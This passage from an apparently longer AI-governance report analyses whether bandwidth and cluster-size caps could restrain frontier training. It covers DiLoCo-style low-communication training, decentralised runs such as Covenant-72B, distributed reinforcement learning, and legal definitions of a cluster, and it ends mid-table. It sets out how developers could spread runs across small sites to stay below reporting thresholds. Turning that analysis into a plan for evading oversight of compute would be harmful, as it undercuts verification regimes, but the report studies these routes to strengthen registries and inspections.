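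A limit on pod size can also exclude legitimate services. The groups of 160 and 144 chips that Huawei and DeepSeek used for inference would not fit in a 72-chip pod, and a 125 MB/s connection between pods would be too slow for mixture-of-experts traffic. A regulator could permit larger pods, but each pod could then train a larger model.

Weather simulation and many of the experiments that AI companies run are neither serving nor frontier training, but all three caps would hinder them if they needed more than one pod. Governments could exempt clusters used for such work, but inspectors would then need another way to find out whether those clusters were also training models.

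## Training with little communication between sites

Lucid's cap would stop a large dense run only if models learn poorly when their replicas rarely exchange updates. Experiments since 2023 suggest that such models learn almost as well as those whose replicas exchange updates often, at least with up to about ten billion parameters and a handful of replicas. The largest model trained this way over the internet, Covenant-72B, is about the size of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Training it took roughly a thousandth as much computation as the largest runs known in 2025.

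Kryś and colleagues distinguish two groups who could use such methods. Large cloud companies could join several of their own data centres for one run, and communities could train a model over the internet on many small clusters. The communities have much slower links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second and calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over it with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years.

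### The DiLoCo algorithm

DiLoCo is short for "distributed low-communication" training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle with two levels of optimisation, an inner one at each site and an outer one across all M sites:

1. Every site starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimiser. The sites exchange nothing during this time.
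3. Each site m subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives its change: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average their changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. The outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient, uses it to update θ, and sends the result to every site for the next round.

The slow links carry data only in the last two steps. If H is 1 and the inner optimiser is plain gradient descent, the procedure is the same as ordinary data parallelism. With a larger H it is a different algorithm, because the copies diverge between exchanges and each site computes gradients for weights that no other site has. The outer optimiser compensates partly through momentum, so each update also continues in the direction of earlier ones. Plain averaging of the weights gave clearly worse models.

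The first experiments were small. The main one trained a model with 150 million parameters at eight simulated sites, which exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same data and computation. Spreading that computation over eight times as many ordinary steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

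*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the method with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and chips on different continents. It found that sending the changes as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones made no noticeable difference.

### What this does to the required bandwidth

The earlier formula for averaging gradients needs only one more term, because the replicas now exchange data once every H steps:

average rate = bF ÷ (3BH) bytes per second

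As before, b is the number of bytes per value, F is the replica's speed in operations per second, and B is the number of tokens it processes per step. The Nvidia rack in the earlier example needed 48 GB/s with 16-bit gradients and a million tokens per step. With H = 100, the average falls to 0.48 GB/s. Sending each value in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces it to 0.12 GB/s, which is 1/400 of the original rate.

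That rate is just under Lucid's cap of 125 MB/s for the same rack. Scher and Thiergart's cap, scaled to the rack's computing power, would be about 180 KB/s, almost 700 times lower.

The average rate is enough only if the rack can send data throughout the round. The rack's 480-billion-parameter model takes 40 seconds per step, so a round of 100 steps lasts 4,000 seconds, and the rack has to send 480 gigabytes in that time. In the original DiLoCo, the chips stop and wait during the exchange. To keep waiting to at most 5% of the total time, the rack must finish the transfer in about 210 seconds, which requires 2.3 GB/s, about 19 times the average.

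Simulations in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) show the same effect for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. To keep the chips computing half the time, ordinary data parallelism needs 126.5 Gb/s and DiLoCo with H = 100 needs 2 Gb/s, a saving of more than 60-fold. To keep them computing 95% of the time, data parallelism needs 323.8 Gb/s and DiLoCo 33.9 Gb/s, a saving of less than tenfold.

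### Streaming DiLoCo: sending while training

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of the waiting in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They divided the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanged the fragments at different times. Each fragment is still exchanged only once every H steps, but the traffic is spread over the round. In a 24-layer model, this reduces peak traffic to one-eighth.

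The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged version arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with its own copy, which has changed slightly in the meantime. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, although the researchers recommend no more than five. The third change was to send each value in 4 bits, which did no measurable harm. Sending only some of the values and setting the rest to zero gave clearly worse results in their tests.

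The paper compares the combined streaming method with data parallelism on a model with one billion parameters, using two replicas and up to 250 billion tokens. In the longest runs, both methods reached a loss of 2.45, but data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes and the streaming method 11. The paper estimates that training over a 1 Gb/s link would take 1,097 hours with data parallelism and 8.75 hours with the streaming method, compared with 6.75 hours if bandwidth were unlimited.

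A boundary cap on the peak rate over a few seconds would restrain the streaming version of DiLoCo much less than the original, which sends everything at once. A cap on the total volume over a longer period would restrain both equally, so a regulator would need to set that too.

### How quality changes with model size and the number of replicas

Charles and colleagues measured DiLoCo's effect on model quality in more detail. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four or eight replicas, using H = 30 and searching for the best settings each time. They fitted curves to the results and used the curves to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how DiLoCo's loss differed from that of ordinary data parallelism with the same number of tokens. A negative figure means DiLoCo did better.

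| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, which makes a bandwidth cap less effective against the large models it targets. Charles and colleagues conclude that their predictions held and that DiLoCo scales better than ordinary training. Their results with two replicas support this, but those with four are less clear. The fitted curves imply that four replicas should beat ordinary training from about 4 billion parameters upwards, yet four replicas were still slightly worse at 10 billion, and the penalty had stopped shrinking. The paper reports no test of eight replicas above 2.4 billion parameters.

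Loss falls slowly as models grow, so even a 1.1% higher loss takes substantial computation to offset. By the same fitted curves, a developer with eight replicas and 2.4 billion parameters would need about 25% more. Epoch AI estimates that going from one replica to eight multiplies the computation needed by 1.5. Its figure is higher partly because its baseline is DiLoCo with a single replica, which does better than ordinary training. Extending the trend to 10,000 replicas gives a factor of about six, though Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate.

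The 2023 experiments also suggest that the benefit of adding replicas diminishes quickly. Going from eight replicas to 64, each doing the same number of steps, used eight times as much data and computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. A developer with a few large sites would therefore lose little quality. Splitting training across thousands of small sites could reduce quality a lot, but nobody has published a controlled test at that scale.

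### Decoupled DiLoCo: training without a common clock

Both earlier versions require all sites to keep in step, so one failed chip or slow site can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, drops this requirement. Each site, which the paper calls a learner, trains at its own speed. A central program on ordinary CPUs collects fragments from the learners, averages them and sends back the result. It can proceed with a single learner's update, but it waits for more if it has time to spare. Learners that have processed more tokens count for more in the average, and a learner that has been offline copies the current state from another before it rejoins.

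The researchers tested the method by simulating failures. They assumed that each chip fails about once a year, so one chip in a cluster of 1.2 million would fail about every 26 seconds. Eight learners would then spend 88% of their time on useful training, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can drop failed chips and carry on. The models they trained were much smaller than those such a cluster would train. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens under these simulated failures, averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, and the data-parallel version averaged 69.7%. Results were also close for models of up to 9 billion parameters and for small mixture-of-experts models.

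Two other tests are more relevant to limits on interconnect. In one, the learners used two generations of Google TPUs that ran at different speeds, and the model performed about as well as one whose learners waited for each other. In the other, extra learners joined for part of the run, as they might if a company used spare capacity at night. Temporarily quadrupling the number of learners cut the training time to 62% of the original, while data parallelism under the same conditions cut it only to 80%. A developer could therefore combine chips of different ages and use sites that are only sometimes free.

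Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. It considers these rates achievable with existing connections between data centres. This is the clearest public demonstration that a large company can train across distant sites, although the model is far smaller than a frontier model.

### The largest runs over the internet

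*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) presents the first model with 10 billion parameters trained across the globe. The developer, Prime Intellect, used DiLoCo with H = 100 and sent the weight changes as 8-bit numbers. At its peak, the run had 14 sites with eight H100s each. The sites alternated between training for about 38 minutes and exchanging updates for 8.3 minutes, so the chips were computing about 82% of the time. The run covered a trillion tokens and took about 6 × 10²² operations.

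*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model seven times as large, with 72.7 billion parameters. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could join without approval. A validator program tested each participant's update on a small sample of data and selected which updates to use, and a blockchain handled the rewards. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the run.

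Covenant-72B saves bandwidth mainly through compression, since its H is only 30. The software divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. This makes an update 146 times smaller than if every change were sent as a 32-bit number, or about 2 gigabytes instead of 290. Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to later updates, so small changes are eventually sent. This may be why the method works even though Streaming DiLoCo's tests with dropped values went badly.

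Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of training, so 94.5% of the time was spent computing. They say each participant was limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. These figures are inconsistent, because uploading a 2-gigabyte update at 110 Mbit/s takes about 145 seconds, and downloading updates from 19 others at 500 Mbit/s takes ten minutes. The 70 seconds would be possible if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs. The run is therefore good evidence that training works with infrequent, heavily compressed updates, but not that it works this efficiently over a 500 Mbit/s connection.

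Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Llama 2 did better on two tests of common-sense reasoning, scoring 84.3% to Covenant-72B's 80.6% on HellaSwag and 80.4% to 75.9% on WinoGrande. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two teams used different training data, so better data could have made up for any quality Covenant-72B lost because of the slow links. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled.

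### The distance to the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times fewer than were used to train xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B is near the top of that range.

Epoch AI puts the computing power of Covenant's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre's. The figure for Covenant is probably ten times too high. Twenty participants working at the pace that Lidin and colleagues describe would manage about 9 × 10¹⁶, and Epoch AI's own comparison with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, implies a similar figure. A frontier data centre would then have more than 3,000 times the computing power of Covenant's network.

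The computation used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. But computation grew only eightfold in the 15 months between the two runs described above, INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026. That is about fivefold per year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but they are a reason not to rely on the 20-fold rate continuing.

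Epoch AI expects computing power, rather than bandwidth, to be the main obstacle to decentralised training. It uses two existing networks to estimate how far such training could grow. At its peak, Folding@home could have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, comparable to the training of GPT-4. Bitcoin's mining equipment cost about $30 billion, enough to build a one-gigawatt AI data centre that could complete a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. On this basis, Epoch AI thinks decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, but does not expect them to match the largest training runs this decade.

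Companies with large budgets have had little reason to train over the internet, because they can build more efficient data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first. Both forecasts assume no government limits interconnect. A strict limit on clusters would give wealthy developers a new reason to adopt these methods, and they have far more chips than any volunteer network.

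### Memory, and methods that do not combine freely

Every DiLoCo site has to hold a full copy of the model and its training state. At 16 bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B needs about 1,160 gigabytes, and eight B200s have about 1,440 gigabytes of memory. The memory of the smallest participant therefore limited the size of the model. This requirement helps explain why one proposal for reporting rules bases a threshold on memory.

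DiLoCo's outer optimiser stores the last shared version of the weights and a momentum term of the same size. Douillard and colleagues calculate that this adds 66% to the memory needed for the weights and the inner optimiser's state. Most of the extra data can stay in cheaper CPU memory until a fragment of the model is due to be synchronised. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this reduces the extra demand on accelerator memory to about 2%. Covenant-72B's software also moves data in and out of CPU memory as it switches between training and exchange.

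A developer could split the model across sites so that no site needs a full copy. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, using a pipeline with activations compressed up to 100-fold. But exchanging updates less often does not reduce a pipeline's traffic, as in Lucid's 60-trillion-parameter case. The ratio of computation to traffic rises as layers get wider, which favours larger models, but the largest example Epoch AI lists has 8 billion parameters.

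Work published in 2026 has reduced some of these drawbacks. Decoupled DiLoCo separately averages the size and direction of the learners' changes, and its developers report that this improves results as the number of learners grows. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) aims to reduce the time chips spend waiting for exchanges. The paper also tested Streaming DiLoCo's overlap on its own, without dividing the model into fragments. In those tests, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model became unstable and failed after about 900 steps with H = 100, and after about 500 steps with the original paper's settings.

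This failure suggests that the savings reported in separate papers may not multiply when methods are combined. Overlap seems to work only because fragments limit how much of the model is out of date at any moment. Epoch AI is optimistic that developers can combine the known methods to train much larger models, but notes that many of them are untested at scale or together. Covenant-72B is the largest test of one combination, and even this test lacks a matching data-parallel model trained on the same data for comparison.

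### Many small sites and compute thresholds

Existing rules and proposed treaties often apply to training runs above a certain amount of computation, and proposed reporting rules apply to sites above a certain size. In a cost analysis from May 2026, Rahman concludes that sites too small to fall under the reporting rules could together complete a run above existing compute thresholds using published methods. The cost rises steeply as the bandwidth between sites falls toward 10 Mbit/s.

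Under the rate formula, each site needs the same bandwidth however few chips it has, so dividing a run among more, smaller sites multiplies the total traffic. The quality penalty also grows with the number of replicas.

The conclusion also depends on extrapolation. The controlled comparisons by Charles and colleagues stop at 10 billion parameters, with at most four replicas at that size, and a run above the thresholds would need a much larger model or many more sites. The penalty for extra replicas shrank with model size up to 2.4 billion parameters, and if that trend continues, the penalty could be smaller than such estimates suggest. It could also be much larger if training many replicas of a large model turns out to be unstable.

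Rahman recommends chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections. All three rely on finding chips and people, so they don't depend on recognising the traffic of a training run. A registry would record who owns each AI chip and reveal when chips are missing from declared sites. Whistleblower programmes suit this kind of training because it tends to involve many people. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* thanks more than two dozen contributors of computing power, and Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants. Inspectors could follow up discrepancies in the registry and reports from whistleblowers.

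*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic about networking limits, citing a judgement that their usefulness is "increasingly questionable" because large runs can now manage with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. This objection is strong against a loose cap such as Lucid's, which is about 1/400 of what the example rack needs for ordinary training. It is much weaker against Scher and Thiergart's cap, which is a millionth of the ordinary rate for Llama 3.1 405B.

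Participants in Covenant-72B, the largest public run so far, sent about 2,200 times less data than if they had sent 16-bit gradients at every step. They received only about 115 times less, because each had to download the updates of all the others. Both savings are within the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart allowed for when they chose their cap.

A strict boundary cap can therefore still work inside declared facilities, where inspectors know the number of chips and can check the network around each pod. No cap applies to chips at small undeclared sites that inspectors don't know about. A government that relied on caps would therefore need Rahman's measures to keep most chips in declared facilities, where the caps would limit what those chips could do together.

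## Reinforcement learning on loosely connected chips

Low-communication training reduces the exchange between replicas that are all learning. Reinforcement learning, which developers use after pre-training to improve a model's reasoning and tool use, inherently needs much less of this exchange. Most of its computation goes into generating answers, and replicas don't need to communicate with each other to do that. In early 2026 the coding-software company Cursor used this to train a model with about a trillion parameters. It generated the answers in clusters in the United States and Europe, which received new weights through ordinary cloud storage.

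### Light traffic out, heavy traffic back

One round of reinforcement learning has four stages:

1. Rollout workers, which are chips running copies of the current model, generate several answers to each problem.
2. A program scores the answers, for example by running tests on code or comparing a result with the known solution.
3. The trainer, a smaller group of chips, computes an update that makes the better answers more likely.
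4. The trainer sends the new weights to the rollout workers.

GRPO, a common method, scores each answer against the others for the same problem. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Prime Intellect discarded such problems and kept generating answers until it had a full batch of useful ones. Harder problems produce fewer useful answers, so they shift even more of the work to the rollout workers.

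The answers contain far less data than the model's weights. Prime Intellect collected 4,096 answers per round, 16 for each of 256 problems. If every answer had run to 10,000 tokens, the longest target length it set, the text would have filled about 160 megabytes at four bytes per token, and the scores would have added almost nothing. The weights of the 32-billion-parameter model filled 62 gigabytes, nearly 400 times as much, and every rollout site needed a full copy. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, also distinguish the small flow of samples from the large flow of weights, which grows with the model.

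A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has one terabyte of weights. Sending them takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, Lucid's proposed boundary cap, and 11.6 days at 1 MB/s, the cap from MIRI's prototype. If the rollout workers had to wait for a complete set of weights after every round, the slower link would make the method useless.

### Working with older weights

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the workers wait for each new version of the model, so every answer comes from the newest one. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets them keep generating with an older version until the new one arrives. The trainer then learns from answers that its current model might not have given, and if the versions differ too much, training can become unstable.

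Prime Intellect tested how much lag training could tolerate on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Rewards rose as they did in synchronous training even when the answers came from model weights up to four steps old. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the team also found that gradients grew less stable in larger models, and it did not repeat the lag test on its 32-billion-parameter model, which it trained with a lag of two steps.

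A lag hides transfer time but doesn't reduce the amount of data transferred. In the terabyte example, a lag of four rounds would easily hide the 2.2-hour transfer if each round lasted an hour, but it would hide the 11.6-day transfer only if each round lasted about three days.

### Sending only the weights that changed

Most of the weights that rollout workers use don't change from one version to the next. The trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, and nearly all of these copies change at every step. But the workers usually run on BF16, a 16-bit format that can't represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value. Reinforcement learning takes very small steps, because larger ones destabilise it, so most weights round to the same BF16 value until several changes have added up.

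Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of a model's 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After eight steps, fewer than 2% had changed. Hu and colleagues found at least 98% unchanged in models of up to 671 billion parameters. The trainer can therefore send only the changed weights and their positions, which gives the workers exactly the same weights as a full copy would.

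The positions take up space too, so leaving out 99% of the values doesn't make an update 100 times smaller by itself. Hu and colleagues measured updates 32 to 54 times smaller than the full weights, and about 60 to 101 times smaller after compression. At those ratios the terabyte example becomes:

| What the trainer sends | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 MB/s | At 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights (1 TB) | 2.2 hours | 11.6 days | 93 days |
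| Changes, 60 times smaller (17 GB) | 2.2 minutes | 4.6 hours | 1.5 days |
| Changes, 100 times smaller (10 GB) | 1.3 minutes | 2.8 hours | 22 hours |

The last column is Scher and Thiergart's boundary cap.

The savings vary with the run and the number format. In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw about 2% of values change per step in two models during part of training, twice the usual figure. In one run of a 30-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues found that 0.61% of values changed in BF16 but only 0.07% in an 8-bit format, because coarser rounding hides more of the changes. Developers who move their rollout workers to 8-bit weights may therefore have several times less data to send.

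### Runs over the internet and between regions

INTELLECT-2 was the first publicly reported reinforcement learning run of this size to use volunteers' machines around the world. Prime Intellect kept the trainer on its own cluster and let anyone contribute rollout workers. Because it could not trust those machines, it had each one send a cryptographic record of its calculations, and validators checked a random sample. Relay servers sent the new weights to the workers in pieces.

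Each broadcast of the full 62 gigabytes took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 Mbit/s. In the main run, the volunteers then needed about 29 minutes to supply enough verified answers for a batch, while the trainer took about 21 minutes per round. The broadcast and the collection of answers together took 43 minutes, or roughly two rounds of training, which fits the lag of two steps. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the trainer's GPUs were hardly ever idle.

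The run is better evidence that the logistics work than that the model learned much. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 76.6% for QwQ-32B, the model it started from. It gained 0.1 points on the 2025 contest and lost 1.9 on a test of following instructions. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so there was less left to gain. Kryś and colleagues cite independent benchmarking in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, but say it is unclear whether the cause is decentralised training or flaws that affect reinforcement learning more widely.

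Prime Intellect trained its later model INTELLECT-3 on one cluster, so that run says little about slow links.

Miahi and Belilovsky reduced bandwidth further by sending updates of about 108 megabytes instead of each model's full 14 gigabytes. They tested this in live runs over the public internet, training two 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics and programming. They calculate that if the GPUs compute for 50 seconds between transfers, keeping them busy 90% of the time would require about 0.2 Gbit/s with this method and 20 Gbit/s without it.

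Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the most important case for policy, a commercial production run with GPUs in three regions and the ordinary processors that host coding tasks in four. The run started from Kimi K2.5, a pre-trained model with 1.04 trillion parameters. At every step the trainer uploaded only the changes to the weights, "a handful of gigabytes", and each rollout cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the full weights. No rollout cluster needed a direct link to the trainer. Workers could also switch to new weights partway through an answer, which kept the later tokens closer to the current model.

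Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own coding benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On the public Terminal-Bench, in Cursor's test set-up, Composer 2 scored 61.7% and Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3%. Some of that gain came from additional pre-training on code before the reinforcement learning began, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the distributed stage. The run does show that a company found this arrangement good enough to train a trillion-parameter model for a commercial product.

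Jiang and colleagues timed transfers of that size between two Amazon cloud regions. Sending a full set of weights for a synthetic trillion-parameter model took 87.5 minutes. Sending only the changed values took 2.5 to 5 minutes, even though they assumed that 3% or 5% of values changed, a higher share than in any real run they measured. They did not train the trillion-parameter model.

Other systems use much faster networks. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a 9-billion-parameter run with 16 trainer GPUs in one data centre and eight rollout GPUs in another, over connections of 200 Gbit/s per machine, which is 200 times the rate Lucid would allow a whole rack. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate groups of GPUs for training and rollouts that share a high-bandwidth network and send complete weights directly from GPU to GPU. Developers with fast links use them for this work,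 but Composer 2 shows that the work can be done without them.

### How much of the computation can be spread out

In INTELLECT-2, generating answers took four to four and a half times as much computation as training on them, or about 80% of the total. Jiang and colleagues report that rollouts take more than 70% of the running time in reinforcement learning with tools, and cite 87% for Kimi K2. Time and computation are different measures, but both suggest that most of the work could run on loosely connected chips. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share to grow as models tackle harder problems.

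Reinforcement learning's share of the computation used to train a frontier model is harder to estimate. INTELLECT-2 and Composer 2 are poor guides because both started from models that other developers had pre-trained. The share matters for a limit on cluster size because rollouts can run outside the main cluster. If reinforcement learning took a tenth of all training computation and rollouts took 80% of that, 8% of the total could run outside the main cluster, compared with 40% if reinforcement learning took half. These shares are illustrations, not estimates of current practice.

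### Why limits on clusters could miss it

A rollout worker does the same work as a chip that serves users, so a limit designed to exempt inference will also exempt most of reinforcement learning. A limit that counts only tightly linked chips will count the trainer but not the workers. For this reason, Kryś and colleagues consider post-training especially well suited to scattered hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list reinforcement learning among the weaknesses of their proposal and call for research into whether it gets around interconnect limits and adds significant capabilities.

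Defenders of limits can answer that reinforcement learning has to start from a pre-trained model, so a limit that stops anyone from pre-training a larger one would leave only existing models to build on. How much protection this gives depends on how much reinforcement learning can improve a fixed model. Some researchers argue that it mostly teaches a model to pick answers it could already find by trying many times, which would keep the gains small. Cursor reports evidence against that view, as Composer 2's best result over several attempts improved during reinforcement learning, along with its average. Capable pre-trained models also already exist, and a limit introduced now would not remove them.

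The trainer also limits the size of a run. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a typical design, with rollout workers spread over several regions but the trainer on one cluster with a fast internal network. A cap on the number of chips in a cluster would therefore limit the whole run. But if rollouts take four times as much computation as training, a trainer of 1,000 chips can keep about 4,000 similar chips busy elsewhere, which would make the run about five times as large as the cluster that inspectors counted.

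Spreading the trainer itself over several sites is harder than spreading pre-training. Miahi and Belilovsky tried it with a variant of DiLoCo on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The trainers could run only four or eight steps between synchronizations, compared with 30 to 500 in the pre-training experiments, because longer gaps left the rollout workers with weights that were too old. Sending only the changes that would affect the 16-bit weights reduced each trainer's update from 30.5 to 1.77 gigabytes, and the models learned about as well as with ordinary DiLoCo.

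Scaled proportionally, the same update for a trillion-parameter model would be about 230 gigabytes. Sending it would take half an hour at Lucid's cap, 2.7 days at 1 MB/s and three weeks at Scher and Thiergart's cap. Nobody has shown that the method works at that size, but the figures suggest that the two stricter caps would keep the trainer inside one pod, while Lucid's might not.

### What boundary caps do to weight delivery

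A boundary cap also slows the transfer of weights to the rollout workers. Kimi K2 is a useful test because Jiang and colleagues cite its rollout time, 12,202 seconds per round. That is 87% of the total, so a full round takes about 3.9 hours. The model's trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes in BF16, so the times in the table above double.

At Lucid's cap of 125 MB/s, sending only the changed weights would take three to four and a half minutes. Even if the workers stopped to wait for the update, the round would last only about 2% longer. Sending the full weights would take 4.4 hours, a little more than one round, but asynchronous training could probably continue despite that delay. The cap therefore would not slow weight delivery enough to prevent reinforcement learning.

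At 1 MB/s, the changed weights would take 5.6 to 9.3 hours to send. If workers waited for them, each round would take 2.4 to 3.4 times as long. If workers kept generating instead, they would fall one to five rounds behind, close to the largest lag Prime Intellect tested. This cap would hinder reinforcement learning on a model of that size but not prevent it. However, the steady traffic would trigger the alert that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest for traffic above 2 gigabytes in an hour.

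Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 KB/s has a much larger effect. Delivery would take about two to three days, and a round that includes this wait would last 12 to 20 times as long, well short of the hundredfold slowdown they wanted for pre-training. A ninefold drop in the number of changed values, like the one Hu and colleagues measured with 8-bit weights, would cut delivery to five to eight hours. Keeping the same slowdown would then require a lower cap, but the current one already leaves little room for ordinary inference.

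The table compares the replies under each kind of limit, for a model the size of Kimi K2.

| Limit | Restrains the pre-training that comes first | Restrains the trainer | Longer rounds if workers wait for changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller domains or slower links per chip | Modestly | Modestly | None, if the outside network stays fast |
| Fewer chips per cluster, outside traffic free | Partly, since sites can train with little communication | Yes, but the run can be five times the trainer's size | None |
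| 125 MB/s per pod | Mainly for models too big for one pod | Perhaps not | About 2% |
| 1 MB/s per pod | Yes | Yes | 2.4 to 3.4 times |
| 125 KB/s per pod | Yes | Yes | 12 to 20 times |

Both of the stricter caps need an exception for loading models, and operators could use that exception for reinforcement learning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that loading sends data in only one direction, unlike ordinary training, which might help inspectors tell the two apart. But the trainer's new weights also travel in one direction, so if inspectors measure only traffic, sending these weights looks like loading another model. Scher and Thiergart's proposal would open a fast connection every 48 hours. If operators could load new weights through it, they could complete one round every two days, about a twelfth of Kimi K2's normal pace.

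Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest closing most of this gap by having operators first place the weights on a server that the inspectors trust. The inspectors would confirm that the weights belong to a permitted model before releasing them to the pod, and a long series of slightly different versions would stand out. This check gives up some of the privacy that made limits on wiring attractive, because inspectors must examine the weights or at least a fingerprint of them.

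## What counts as one training cluster

Cursor used GPUs in three regions for a single reinforcement learning run, so a regulator could count them as three clusters or as one. That choice affects any limit on the number of linked chips and any rule that requires companies to report large clusters. Governments and researchers have tried three criteria for what counts as one cluster: whether the chips share a location, a network or a training job.

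### Place, network and job

Stated exactly enough for a rule, the criteria are:

1. Place: two chips belong to the same cluster if they are on the same site.
2. Network: two chips belong to the same cluster if a chain of links joins them and every link in the chain carries more than a stated rate.
3. Job: two chips belong to the same cluster if, within a stated period, they help to train the same model.

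Location is the easiest criterion to check, because an inspector needs only a boundary for the site and a count of the chips inside it. Smaller sites are harder to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

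To apply the network criterion, inspectors have to trace cables, read each port's speed and look for lines that leave the building. The bandwidth threshold has to be much lower than the one that defines a scale-up domain, because a cluster also includes the slower network between domains. Inspectors can check rated speeds by examining the equipment, but they have to measure continuously to check how much data the links carry.

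An inspector could not tell from the buildings and cables alone whether two data halls joined by a fast link were training one model or two. The inspector would need the records of the scheduler (the software that assigns chips to tasks), the training logs, or the model weights, which could show whether updates from one hall had reached the other.

### How legal texts and drafts define a cluster

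President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report large computing clusters. It defined a cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

While the order was still in force, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry it out. The text in the Federal Register (2024) kept the capacity figure but dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. It instead covered machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s". "Transitively" means that if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, all three count together, even without a direct link from A to C. The Department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds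 for models and clusters. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the rule as unfinished that November, two months before the order was revoked.

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Their "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are "physically co-located", if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The draft's examples include one GB200 NVL72 rack, one CloudMatrix 384, and three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building.

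| Text | Place | Network | Job | Size | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
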